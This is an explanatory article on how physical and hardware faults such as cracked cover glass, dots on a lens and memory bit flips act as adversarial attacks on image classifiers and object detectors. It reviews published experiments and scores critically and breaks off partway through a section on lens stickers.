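# Physical and hardware faults as adversarial attacks on image classifiers

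## How a camera-based classifier works and where faults can enter

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "hamster". A detector finds several objects in one picture, draws a box around each and labels every box. A face matcher compares two pictures and scores how likely they are to show the same person. Today, all three are nearly always neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. The constants in these calculations, called weights, are set by training on many example pictures.

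Around 2013, researchers discovered that carefully chosen changes to a picture, too small for a person to notice, can make these networks return a wrong label with high confidence. Most later work on such adversarial attacks edits the pixels of the digital picture. A smaller line of work exploits hardware and physical effects such as cracked glass over the camera, dots on the lens, flickering lamps, radio interference on a cable, and memory cells that lose their contents. Each of these involves a non-software fault, meaning a wrong image or computation caused by the physical state of the scene, camera or chip, without anyone editing code or image files.

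### From light to label

Take a camera behind a clear cover on a car, pointing at a stop sign. Light from the sign meets the protective glass first. Clean glass passes it on almost unchanged, but a crack or a scratch scatters part of it, and the scattered light lands in the picture as lines or smears. The damage need not show all the time. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, studied small scratches on covers and found that the picture stayed ordinary until a bright compact source, such as a headlamp, lit the damaged spot and drew a streak. (They tested models that estimate distance from a single picture, not classifiers.)

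Behind the cover, the lens focuses light from each point of the scene onto a separate small patch of the sensor. Anything stuck to the lens is too close to be in focus, so a small dot becomes a soft tinted blur over part of the picture. Light from a strong lamp shining into the lens reflects between its glass surfaces and leaves bright spots and haze, called flare. Many cameras also use a motion sensor to detect shake and shift the lens or image sensor to cancel it, so a false motion reading makes the stabiliser blur the picture.

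The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, devices that turn light into electrical charge, with roughly one per pixel. Photodiodes respond to brightness but not colour, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the grid. Bryce Bayer proposed the usual layout, the Bayer pattern, at Kodak in 1975 (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021, *Mobile Computational Photography*). A converter then turns the charges into the numbers that form the raw image. Most camera sensors expose and read the grid row by row (a rolling shutter), so a lamp that flickers too fast for the eye to see can leave bands across the picture.

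The charge on a photodiode does not record where the light came from. *Sensor Security* (2022) treats this as the root problem of nearly all sensors, which receive analogue, unencrypted signals and cannot distinguish genuine ones from planted ones. Later encryption protects messages between digital parts, but it doesn't help much because, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), no method exists for authenticating the measurement itself.

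*Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) points out that in many systems the sensor, the image processor and the chip that runs the application are physically separate. The raw image therefore has to travel over a connection, where radio interference can damage or drop rows of the image, which also disrupts the colour mosaic.

The image signal processor (ISP), a chip or software stage, then turns the raw readings into a finished picture. Delbracio and colleagues describe its steps. The ISP subtracts the small reading that the sensor gives even in darkness. It fills in values for photodiodes that the factory has listed as dead or stuck, using their neighbours, and brightens the edges of the frame, where less light arrives. Then it uses the surrounding pixels to estimate the two colours that each photodiode did not measure, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary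 photograph are estimates. White balance, noise reduction, tone adjustment and compression usually follow. Manufacturers tune these steps differently even on identical ISP hardware, so the same light can produce different pixels in two cameras. An attacker can exploit this by designing a scene that causes an error only when one camera's ISP processes it. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *ILLRAW* that noise reduction can also remove fine structure, particularly in dark areas and near overexposed ones.

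From this stage on, a fault can affect the classifier without altering the image. According to *BARE-AI* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI hardware, a network's weights are stored in separate memory chips or on the processor, as 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers or as 8-bit integers. A physical disturbance can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and the effect of such a bit flip depends heavily on which bit it hits. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which flips in the high exponent bits, which set a floating-point number's scale, did disproportionate damage. In one of them, single flips in the most significant bits could push a network to near-random output.

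The chip can miscalculate even when every weight is intact. A brief disturbance of its supply voltage or clock, an electromagnetic pulse, or a laser can corrupt one step of the arithmetic, and later steps then use the wrong result.

The network's final output is a score for each possible label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. In the basic pipeline, no stage checks the image or the calculation for faults, so a photograph with a crack across it still gets a label.

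### The pixel-noise attack

The classic attack starts after the camera has finished its work. The attacker takes the finished image x, whose correct label is y, and searches for a small change d to its pixels. Every trained model comes with a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as a maximisation:

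maximise L(θ, x + d, y) over all d in S

θ stands for the model's weights and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. In the most common version, S contains every d that changes no pixel value by more than a small bound e. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, e might be 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The bound is a rough substitute for what a person wouldn't notice. Other versions limit the number of altered pixels or the overall distance between the two images. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes all three measures.

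Why should such small changes matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a piece of arithmetic. Consider the simplest possible model, which multiplies each input by its weight and adds everything up into a score. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by e and lowers each input that has a negative weight by e. Every one of these changes pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

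e × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. With m = 0.01 and e = 8/255, the score moves by (8/255) × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 47. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities exponentially, so a lead of 5 over the next label already means odds of about 150 to 1. A shift of 47 swamps almost any lead.

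If each change is instead equally likely to be up or down, the effects mostly cancel and the average shift is zero. A typical shift then grows with the square root of n rather than with n. If every weight has size 0.01, a typical shift is about 0.12, nearly 400 times smaller than when changes of the same size all push the sum in one direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar gap in real networks. They calculated the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and changed each pixel by e in the direction of the gradient's sign. A network trained to classify handwritten digits got 89.4 per cent of the resulting images wrong. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error on attacked images at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the type of noise. Training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

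The sum is exact only for a linear model, and researchers dispute how far it explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network does not behave linearly between a picture and its attacked version. The two lie in different linear regions, and the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares the linear explanation with two others, gaps in the training data and reliance on fragile features, and reports no agreement among them. The example is best read as showing that when a model has 150,000 inputs, many small pushes add up if their directions are chosen rather than random.

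An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, which is harder. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's inner workings. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, attackers usually get around this by sending the model many queries, building a substitute model to attack, or hoping that an attack on one model transfers to another, as it often does.

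The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same formula. For each batch of training pictures, the developer first searches for the d that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it kept 46 per cent accuracy against the strongest attack they tried. The protection covers the changes in S and does not necessarily extend to others. A white crack across a dark picture changes some pixels by nearly the full range of brightness, so it lies far outside any S defined by a bound like 8/255.

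### Printed pictures and stickered signs

Early attacks assumed that the attacker could give the model an edited file directly. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether the added noise would survive a real camera, with its blur, sensor noise and ISP. They computed pixel noise against Inception v3, a standard classifier for everyday photographs, and printed both clean and attacked pictures. They then photographed the prints with a handheld phone in normal indoor light, cropped the photographs automatically and ran the classifier on them. Each test used 102 images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

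The crude one-step gradient attack, with a bound of 16/255, worked about as well after the images were printed and photographed. The classifier got 36.3 per cent of the attacked files right and 36.4 per cent of the photographs. A more refined targeted attack cut accuracy to 1 per cent on the files, but accuracy on the photographs was 60 per cent, against 71 per cent for clean prints from the same batch. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to the subtlety of the refined noise, which depends on exact pixel values that printing and photography disturb. In a separate test of artificial distortions, changes in brightness and contrast did little to weaken the attacks, whereas blur, added noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90 per cent of the refined ones. In a small black-box demonstration, some printed pictures also fooled a phone app that ran a different model.

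A camera filters out some adversarial changes but not all, so physical attackers make changes large enough to still register in the image. Fang and colleagues observe that most physical attacks use alterations that people can see, and rely on people not finding them suspicious.

In the best-known example, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign, in places and shapes that they had optimised against their own road-sign classifier. The attack was white-box and targeted, with "Speed Limit 45" as the target class. It succeeded from all 15 camera positions in the stationary test and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a car driving towards the sign. The experimenters cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When a program cropped it less precisely, targeted success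 against the same model averaged 70 per cent.

Researchers have disputed almost from the start how well these attacks work outside the laboratory. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the early exchange, in which one group reported that the stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues had meanwhile extended their method to a detector. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a large test of commercial sign readers, found that published attacks could work every time against one function of one product, but did much worse overall than the academic results suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory after recognising it, so an attack that works only in some frames may have no effect.

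The stickered stop sign falls outside the category of non-software faults because the camera records the defaced sign accurately and the chip computes correctly on the image. As He and colleagues point out, a sticker affects every vehicle that passes that one sign, whereas damage to a camera affects one vehicle and potentially everything it passes. An inspector would also have to check the camera rather than the sign. Flickering lamps and projected light are borderline cases because they start outside the camera. They count as non-software faults because the flare or bands arise in the lens or sensor, and a person standing at the same spot would not see them on the object.

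### How a non-software fault differs from pixel noise

Pixel noise enters only through the finished image file, while a physical or hardware fault can enter at any stage from the camera's cover glass to the classifier's last multiplication. Bit flips and calculation errors don't change the image, so a person who checks it for tampering would find nothing wrong.

Pixel noise and faults also have different limits. A researcher picks a numerical bound for pixel noise, and the attacker may set every pixel freely within it, whereas physics limits what a fault can do. A scratch can produce a streak far brighter than any noise bound allows, but only where the geometry of the scratch, lens and lamp puts it. He and colleagues therefore searched over the shape of the scratch and computed the pixels from that. Similarly, someone who disturbs a memory chip can change a weight enormously but cannot freely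 choose which bits to flip.

Pixel noise is also optimised by definition, while a fault may or may not be. Nobody chose the form of a random fault with any model in mind. Engineers have long studied such faults. *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples* (Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari, 2024) defines a sensor fault as a departure from the working state in at least one parameter, and separates internal causes such as dead pixels from external ones such as broken glass or condensation. A crack's starting point and angle may be accidental, even though it spreads according to the mechanics of glass. An optimised fault has the same physical nature, but somebody searched for a form that makes a model fail. For scratches, He and colleagues did this by scoring candidate patterns on a substitute model. The linear example implies that this search should matter a great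 deal, but the analogy is loose because a crack is large and structured, unlike a scatter of tiny independent changes, and can hide the part of the object that the classifier needs.

Attacks also differ in how long the change lasts. An attacker usually computes new pixel noise for each image. A scratch stays on the lens and has to work on every frame without adjustment, so it is harder to optimise, but the attacker can leave once it is made. He et al. separate attacks that need somebody present from passive ones, and constant effects from those that wait for a trigger. A dot on the lens is passive and always visible. Their scratch is also passive but shows only when a bright source lights it. Projected flare ends when somebody switches off the lamp. A flipped bit in memory stays until something rewrites the weight, while a disturbed calculation may corrupt only one output.

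### How researchers measure the damage

Researchers usually measure attacks on classifiers by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong output that the attacker wanted. The rate depends on which attempts are counted. Eykholt and colleagues counted only camera positions from which the classifier recognised the clean sign, so that they would not credit the stickers with errors the model makes anyway. With the printed pictures, for example, the classifier mislabelled about 20 per cent of the clean prints, compared with about 64 per cent of the photographs for the one-step attack with the 16/255 bound. When a fault hits the weights or the arithmetic, researchers often report the fall in accuracy over a whole test set instead.

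Detectors need another measure, because they can miss an object, report one that isn't there or put the box in the wrong place. For each kind of object, average precision (AP) combines the share of the detector's boxes that are right with the share of real objects it finds. It runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and a successful attack lowers it. A box counts as right if it overlaps the true one by at least a set fraction. Prabhakar and colleagues report AP at overlaps of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, counting only objects that lie where the crack pattern falls.

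Both figures are for a model alone, not a complete system such as a car or a door lock. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on attacks and defences for the sensors of autonomous vehicles, stress that a successful attack on one component does not necessarily harm the whole system. Later stages can remove an error, for example when a second sensor contradicts the camera. They can also prolong it, since software that tracks objects from frame to frame may carry a mistake through frames in which the attack failed.

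## Cracked glass in front of the camera

The glass over a camera can break when a stone hits it or when heat and pressure build up inside the housing. Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari, at the University of Michigan, studied how broken glass affects object detectors. They published a first account in 2024, cited earlier for its definition of a sensor fault, and presented a heavily revised version, *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2026), at the AI conference AAAI. All the models they scored were detectors, so none of the figures below apply to a pure classifier.

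### Two experiments with real glass

Indoors, Prabhakar and colleagues broke or scratched sheets of tempered glass and fixed them in front of a camera pointed at a stationary vehicle. They varied the force and the number of impact points to produce damage ranging from fine scratches to heavy fractures, and photographed the scene with the focus near and far. Even minor scratches showed up in the pictures, and glass with several fractures could blur almost the whole image. They studied only how the damage looked, which gave them an idea of what a simulated crack should look like.

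In the outdoor experiment, the researchers put a small camera on a car's dashboard, behind a coin-sized crack in the windscreen, and filmed a vehicle and a pedestrian moving across the scene in daylight. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on the frames. It missed the vehicle in most of them and detected something that wasn't there in almost every one. It detected the pedestrian only intermittently and sometimes labelled the person a surfboard.

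In one frame the crack had the opposite effect. YOLOv8 gave the car a confidence of 0.92, compared with 0.75 in the comparison frame. Prabhakar and colleagues link this to the car's clearly defined edge, as seen through the crack.

This evidence is limited to one crack, one car and one pedestrian, and the supplement describes the outcome in words rather than counts. It does show that an ordinary crack can make a working detector fail. A coin-sized crack presumably does so much harm because it is right in front of the camera and fills a large part of the view.

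### Simulating a crack

The researchers needed thousands of cracked images to measure how often detectors fail, but they found only 65 usable photographs of broken glass online. The 3D graphics programs Maya and Blender did not give them enough control over the physics, and ArcSim, the closest existing simulator, took about 20 hours to produce high-resolution output. So they wrote a simpler simulator that produces and renders a crack in about 1.6 seconds.

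The program begins by scattering 10,000 points at random over a flat sheet and joining neighbouring points into a mesh of triangles. Cracks can run only along the sides of the triangles, so the program uses constrained Delaunay triangulation to avoid badly shaped triangles, which would give the cracks unrealistic edges.

The program then picks a random impact point and a random direction for the blow. The glass breaks at that point if

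σ_V > σ_C / S

where σ_V is the effective stress at the impact point, σ_C is the stress at which samples of the glass break in simple tests, and S is a safety factor. With S = 2, for instance, the simulated glass breaks at half the stress that broke the samples. For their main runs, the researchers set the impact force to 500 units and let the crack spread until the stress reached a threshold of 300.

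Stress passes from the impact point to the neighbouring points. Each neighbour receives the stress at the impact point multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the direction of the blow and the direction to that neighbour. If the stress at the impact point is 500 units, a neighbour straight ahead receives all 500, one at 45 degrees receives 354, and one at 60 degrees receives 250, which is below the threshold.

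The program moves to the most stressed neighbour and repeats the calculation, so the crack keeps growing without further push, as it does in real glass. The stress decreases as the crack bends. If the same multiplication applied at every step and each step turned the path by 30 degrees, the stress would fall to 433, 375, 325 and 281, and the crack would stop at the fourth step.

At each stage, the program adds up the positive and negative stresses around the point separately and follows whichever total is larger, because splitting the glass there relieves the most stress. It advances only along the most stressed edges, although it still updates the stress at all the neighbours. If stress could spread along every edge at once, the cracks would double back on themselves, a known problem in earlier fracture simulations.

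These steps produce the main fracture lines. To add the secondary ones, the program connects the points that came under high stress with a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins them all. The main lines and the tree together form the finished crack.

The remaining steps turn this line drawing into something a camera might record. The program treats each crack segment as a tiny mirror and calculates its brightness from the angle of the light striking it, using the average colour of the light source. This is a strong simplification, because the formula covers light reflected by a crack, while a camera behind the glass mostly receives light that has passed through the glass.

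Finally, the program adjusts the image to match the camera's focus. If the camera is focused on distant traffic, the program blurs the crack and lays it over the sharp street scene as a translucent pattern. If the camera is focused on the glass, the program keeps the crack sharp and blurs the street.

There is a much easier way to put damage on a picture. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a set of driving images with artificial sensor damage, uses ready-made pictures of scratches and mixes them into each image pixel by pixel:

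new pixel = (1 − a) × scene pixel + a × scratch pixel

where a runs from 0 (only the scene shows) to 1 (only the scratch shows). With a = 0.5, a dark road pixel of value 40 and a white scratch pixel of value 220 give 130. This mixing is quick and the scratches look real, but the variety depends on how many scratch pictures somebody has collected. A fracture simulator can keep producing new patterns.

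### What the cracks did to three detectors

Prabhakar and colleagues compared photographed cracks with simulated ones. They shifted, flipped and cropped their 65 photographs to make 10,000 images, which still show only 65 real fractures. They also generated 10,000 simulated cracks. They laid the cracks over the validation images of KITTI and BDD100K, two public datasets of street scenes filmed from cars, and MS-COCO, a public dataset of everyday photographs.

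The experiments used a different pretrained detector for each dataset: YOLOv8 for KITTI, PVTv2 (a transformer) for BDD100K, and the older Faster R-CNN for MS-COCO. Differences in scores between datasets could therefore come from the detector, the images, or both.

These are the average precision scores, in per cent, at an overlap of 0.5 (in the cracked images, only objects within the crack pattern count):

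| Dataset and detector | Object | Clean | Simulated cracks | Photographed cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 25.64 | 17.84 | 69.72 |
| | Car | 58.99 | 57.73 | 50.70 |
| | Truck | 12.39 | 3.76 | 3.59 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Pedestrian | 66.47 | 25.95 | 54.33 |
| | Car | 80.37 | 56.78 | 70.14 |
| | Truck | 61.97 | 52.02 | 52.83 |
| MS-COCO, Faster R-CNN | Person | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
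| | Food | 35.34 | 30.65 | 28.07 |
| | Vehicles | 2.14 | 1.87 | 1.45 |

The BDD100K results are the clearest, because the detector started from reasonable scores and all of them fell. The pedestrian score dropped by 12 points with photographed cracks and by more than 40 with simulated ones. At the stricter overlap threshold of 0.75, however, the car score fell only from 46.23 on clean images to 45.97 with photographed cracks and 42.99 with simulated ones. Simulated cracks therefore seem to have made the detector miss mainly cars that it had boxed loosely on clean images, while it still found most of the cars it had located precisely.

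On KITTI, trucks lost about 70 per cent of their score with either type of crack. The researchers attribute this to trucks taking up more of the picture, but the BDD100K results don't support that explanation. There, trucks lost fewer points than cars or pedestrians with both types of crack.

The MS-COCO figures for people are practically worthless as evidence about cracks. The score fell from 0.035 per cent to 0.024, but the clean score was already so low that the detector was getting almost nothing right before anyone added a crack. Detectors of this type normally find people in MS-COCO photographs without much trouble, so the scoring procedure is the more likely cause of the low score. The 2024 version supports this, since Prabhakar and colleagues used YOLOv8 there and got a clean score of 0.03 for people at the same overlap. They note that many objects in MS-COCO are too small to give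 meaningful results, which is why they pooled its categories into broad groups. The food scores are more usable, and they fell moderately.

### Why a cracked camera can score higher

The strangest result in the table is the pedestrian score on KITTI, which rose from 25.64 to 69.72 under photographed cracks. It also rose at the two other overlap thresholds reported in the extended version of the paper, from 32.67 to 81.39 at 0.25 and from 6.83 to 33.88 at 0.75. Simulated cracks lowered the score at all three thresholds.

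Prabhakar and colleagues relate the result to the windscreen experiment, where an edge raised the detector's confidence in the car. They conclude that average precision depends heavily on the particular crack pattern. That is plausible, but helpful edges would have had to appear around many pedestrians to nearly triple the score.

A crack can also raise average precision by suppressing false boxes, because the score falls when a detector reports objects that aren't there. Suppose some pictures contain ten pedestrians. On the clean pictures the detector boxes all ten, but two of every three boxes are wrong at every level of confidence, which gives an average precision of about 33 per cent. Now a crack hides three of the pedestrians and nearly all the false boxes, leaving seven correct boxes ranked above a single false one. The average precision rises to 70 per cent, although the detector misses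 three people it found before. The paper reports only the combined score, so we can't tell whether anything like this happened on KITTI.

The baseline may also be at fault. The table has a single clean score for each kind of object, but the photographed and simulated cracks cover different objects. If the clean score includes many small, distant pedestrians and the photographed cracks fell mostly on large, close ones, the score would rise even if the cracks had no effect on the detector. Scoring the same pedestrians with and without each crack would settle this.

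Small samples could also play a part. The 2024 version included cracks drawn by a neural network, and under these the KITTI truck score was exactly 33.33 at all three overlap thresholds, up from 12.39 or less on clean images. Scores usually drop as the required overlap rises, so a constant one third looks like the result of testing on only a handful of trucks.

Cracked glass can still make detection worse. In the windscreen video, the same detector repeatedly failed to detect the one pedestrian it was meant to find.

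Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) reused the crack simulator in *SLAM Adversarial Lab* and also found uneven results. They tested SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) systems, which work out a camera's own path from its video. They generated one crack for each video and kept it fixed from frame to frame, as a real crack would be. On an indoor recording, the most severe crack raised the average position error of ORB-SLAM3, a classical system that tracks distinctive points in the image, from 1.0 to 17.1 centimetres. The error of MASt3R-SLAM, which relies on a neural network, rose from 1.7 to 8.8 centimetres, while that of DROID-SLAM, also a neural system, fell from 11.4 to 10.9.

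The crack hardly changed DROID-SLAM's error, but on clean video that error was already about ten times ORB-SLAM3's. With the severe crack, DROID-SLAM was the more accurate of the two. The system that is more accurate with clean glass can therefore be the wrong choice when it has to keep working with damaged glass, though this result comes from a single recording.

### How realistic the simulated cracks are

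Prabhakar and colleagues checked their simulated cracks against photographed ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

D(P, Q) = sum over all x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It was 0.36 between simulated and photographed cracks. For scale, the researchers also compared KITTI street scenes with photographs of cats, which gave 2.434. They conclude that the simulated cracks resemble real ones.

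The comparison with cats is a very weak test. Crack pictures mostly show pale lines on a plain background, so almost any two sets of them will be closer to each other than pictures of streets are to pictures of cats. The researchers also found similarly small differences between the two sets of cracks after laying them over KITTI images, but both sets then contain the same streets, which by itself lowers the divergence.

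The result also depends on how one turns a set of images into a distribution, which the AAAI paper does not specify. If the distribution is just the share of pixels at each brightness, the measure does not depend on where the pixels are. The divergence would then be zero between a picture with a long white crack across a pedestrian and one with the same white pixels heaped in a corner, though a detector would probably treat them very differently.

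The detection scores are a more direct test, and they differed widely between simulated and photographed cracks. On KITTI, one type raised the pedestrian score and the other lowered it. On BDD100K, simulated cracks lowered the pedestrian score by more than three times as many points as photographed cracks did. The divergence therefore doesn't predict how a detector will respond.

The 2024 version was more cautious on this point. Prabhakar and colleagues measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception distance, which passes the images through a trained classifier and compares the averages and spread of its internal values. They reported that the artificial cracks did not match the distribution of the real ones but could still cause the same problems for a detector. The later paper was more favourable, but it used both a new measure and a new way of drawing the cracks, so it is hard to say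 how much the cracks themselves improved.

The first version also had a neural emulator, a network trained to imitate the simulator, but the AAAI paper dropped it. One part of the network learned to recover physical settings, such as the force and point of impact, from a picture of a crack. Another part learned to draw new cracks, with a penalty whenever the settings recovered from them fell outside the simulator's range.

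Emulated cracks lowered scores the most on MS-COCO, where the food score fell from 29.11 to 4.69, but they raised the KITTI pedestrian score to 83.07, higher than photographed cracks did. The 2024 paper interpreted the MS-COCO losses as a sign that emulated cracks were harder for the detector to handle. The losses could equally mean that the emulator drew patterns that broken glass never produces.

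The AAAI version drops the emulator and adds the rendering based on reflected light, the spanning tree, both experiments with real glass, the BDD100K images and two additional detectors. The KITTI scores for simulated cracks are the same in both versions to the second decimal, even though the later paper describes a new way of drawing the cracks. These scores were probably carried over from 2024, in which case only the other two datasets show the effect of the newer cracks.

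### Whether a crack is an attack

The researchers define an adversarial sample as an input that a model handled correctly until some added error made the model fail. By this definition, a raindrop on the lens can produce one. They describe cracked glass as a black-box attack because it requires no knowledge of the model, and in the same passage they say the cracks occur naturally and are "not artificially crafted to exploit specific model vulnerabilities".

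The simulator draws the point and direction of impact at random, and no detector's output affects the shape of the crack. The cracks are therefore random faults, whereas even a black-box attacker normally searches for something that fools a model. *Adversarial camera stickers*, the closest earlier work the researchers cite, uses a pattern computed to cause a chosen error.

Leaving out the search for a damaging pattern can matter a great deal, at least for scratches. He et al. tested one of the distance-estimating models on night-time scenes. Scratches optimised to make a vehicle seem closer shifted its estimated distance by an average of 32 per cent of the true distance, compared with 3 per cent for random scratches drawn from the same range of shapes.

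A vandal can attack a camera by breaking the glass in front of it, but covering the lens would be simpler and more reliable. An attacker could also optimise the fault by running the fracture simulator thousands of times and keeping the pattern that a detector handles worst. Prabhakar and colleagues did not try this. Reproducing the chosen pattern in real glass would be difficult, because a crack spreads by itself once it has started.

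The terms safety engineers use suit cracked glass better than "attack" does, because they don't depend on anyone's intentions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes its terms from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. In the standard, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a gap between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of some intended behaviour. For example, a cracked lens is a fault, a missing box around a pedestrian is an error, and a car not braking is a failure. Possenti and colleagues class lens damage as a hardware fault, alongside dead pixels.

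Calling a crack a fault also draws attention to a different remedy, detecting that the camera is damaged. Prabhakar and colleagues propose using simulated cracks to make detectors more robust, but they don't report training one on them. Possenti and colleagues point out that systems which combine several sensors can already compensate for a degraded camera, often without identifying which sensor is at fault. Their software can add 41 kinds of camera fault to driving images at four levels of severity, and it labels every affected frame, so developers can use the frames to train and test programs that recognise a damaged camera.

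## Translucent dots stuck on the lens

Unlike a crack, a sticker can be placed where an attacker chooses. Li, Schmidt and Kolter presented *Adversarial camera stickers* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019. They printed a few coloured dots on transparent film, fixed the film over a camera lens and made an image classifier mistake a chosen kind of object for another. Earlier physical attacks, such as the stickered stop sign, altered the object itself. This was the first to alter the camera, so one sticker affects every object of the chosen kind that the camera films.

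### Why a dot becomes a soft patch

Light from each point of a distant scene arrives across the whole opening of the lens, which focuses it onto one spot on the sensor. A small dot on the front of the lens blocks only part of that light, so it appears in the picture as a translucent patch. The share of light blocked falls gradually towards the sides of the patch, which gives it a soft edge. Li and colleagues found that below a certain size, shrinking the printed dot makes the patch fainter but no smaller. A sticker on the lens therefore can't reproduce the fine grain of ordinary pixel noise, however finely it is printed.

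They modelled the patch with the mixing rule that *Occluded nuScenes* uses for scratches, except that the strength of the mixing, a, now fades with distance from the centre:

new pixel = (1 − a) × scene pixel + a × dot colour

a = a_max × exp(−d^β), where d = (distance from the dot's centre / r)²

a_max is the opacity at the centre, r is the effective radius and β controls how sharply the edge drops. For example, if a_max = 0.3, β = 1 and r = 40 pixels, and the red channel is 0.2 in the scene and 0.8 in the dot's colour, the pixel at the centre becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Forty pixels out, the opacity a is 0.11 and the result is 0.27. At 80 pixels the dot has practically no effect. If there are several dots, the program applies the rule for each in turn, using the previous result as the new scene.

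### Fitting the model to real dots

Unconstrained optimisation of this formula could produce a huge opaque dot or neon colours that no printer can print, so Li and colleagues first measured real dots. They fixed a camera in place, photographed a scene with and without a printed dot in front of the lens, and adjusted the formula until the simulated picture matched the real one as closely as possible. They measured the match by structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical pictures.

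The fit needed a good starting guess. If the simulated dot doesn't overlap the real one, moving it slightly doesn't change how well they match, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move it. The researchers started from the dot's known position and estimated its colour from 50 printed colours, using a linear relation between the printed and photographed values in each channel. They then adjusted one group of parameters at a time.

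The researchers derived a single radius, opacity and edge shape from fifty dots and kept these values fixed. They also limited the palette to the ten colours in which one randomly placed dot most often made a classifier fail. Only the position and colour of each dot could vary. These restrictions made the attack much weaker. Without them, a simulated pattern made the classifier label 83 per cent of street signs as "projector", but the pattern was too opaque to pass unnoticed and used colours that the sticker could not reproduce.

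### One pattern for every image of a class

Like a scratch, a sticker can't be adjusted from frame to frame, so the same dots have to work on every picture of the object, from any angle and distance. Researchers call this a universal perturbation. Li and colleagues looked for the pattern p that maximises

the sum over all images x of L(p(x), true label) − L(p(x), target label)

where p(x) is the image with the dots added and L is the loss. The first term pushes the answer away from "keyboard", say, and the second pulls it towards "mouse".

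This function has many peaks and no natural starting point, so the researchers used a crude search. A grid of 45 by 45 positions and a choice of ten colours give 20,250 options per dot. The program tries every option for the first dot, keeps the best, does the same for each of the other dots, and repeats the cycle until nothing improves. One round for six dots takes 121,500 trials, whereas testing every combination would take about 7 × 10²⁵. Finally, the attack, which is white-box, uses gradients to adjust the positions off the grid.

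An attacker who places six dots, each with two coordinates and a colour, controls 18 numbers, compared with 150,528 for pixel noise on a 224 by 224 picture. The idea that many small changes add up to fool the classifier fits poorly here, because the attacker has few choices and each one changes thousands of neighbouring pixels together.

### Simulated and printed dots

The attack was tested on ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. In simulation, six dots cut the model's accuracy on pictures of keyboards from 85 to 48 per cent. It labelled 36 per cent of the pictures "mouse", a label it had given to almost none of them without the dots. Across 50 randomly chosen classes, each paired with a random target class, accuracy fell from 74 to 42 per cent, and the model gave the target label to an average of 31 per cent of the pictures.

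The better-known rate of 49.6 per cent is also for keyboards labelled as mice in simulation, but with ten dots. The rate was 27.9 per cent with one dot and 38.2 per cent with seven. Li and colleagues put only six dots on the real stickers because more would have been easier to notice, so there is no physical result to compare with the 49.6 per cent.

For the physical test they filmed objects through the stickers and classified 1,000 frames of each video:

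| Object | Target label | Correct | Target | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 271 | 548 | 181 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 320 | 522 | 158 |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 194 | 605 | 201 |
| Street sign | Envelope | 222 | 525 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 330 | 427 | 243 |

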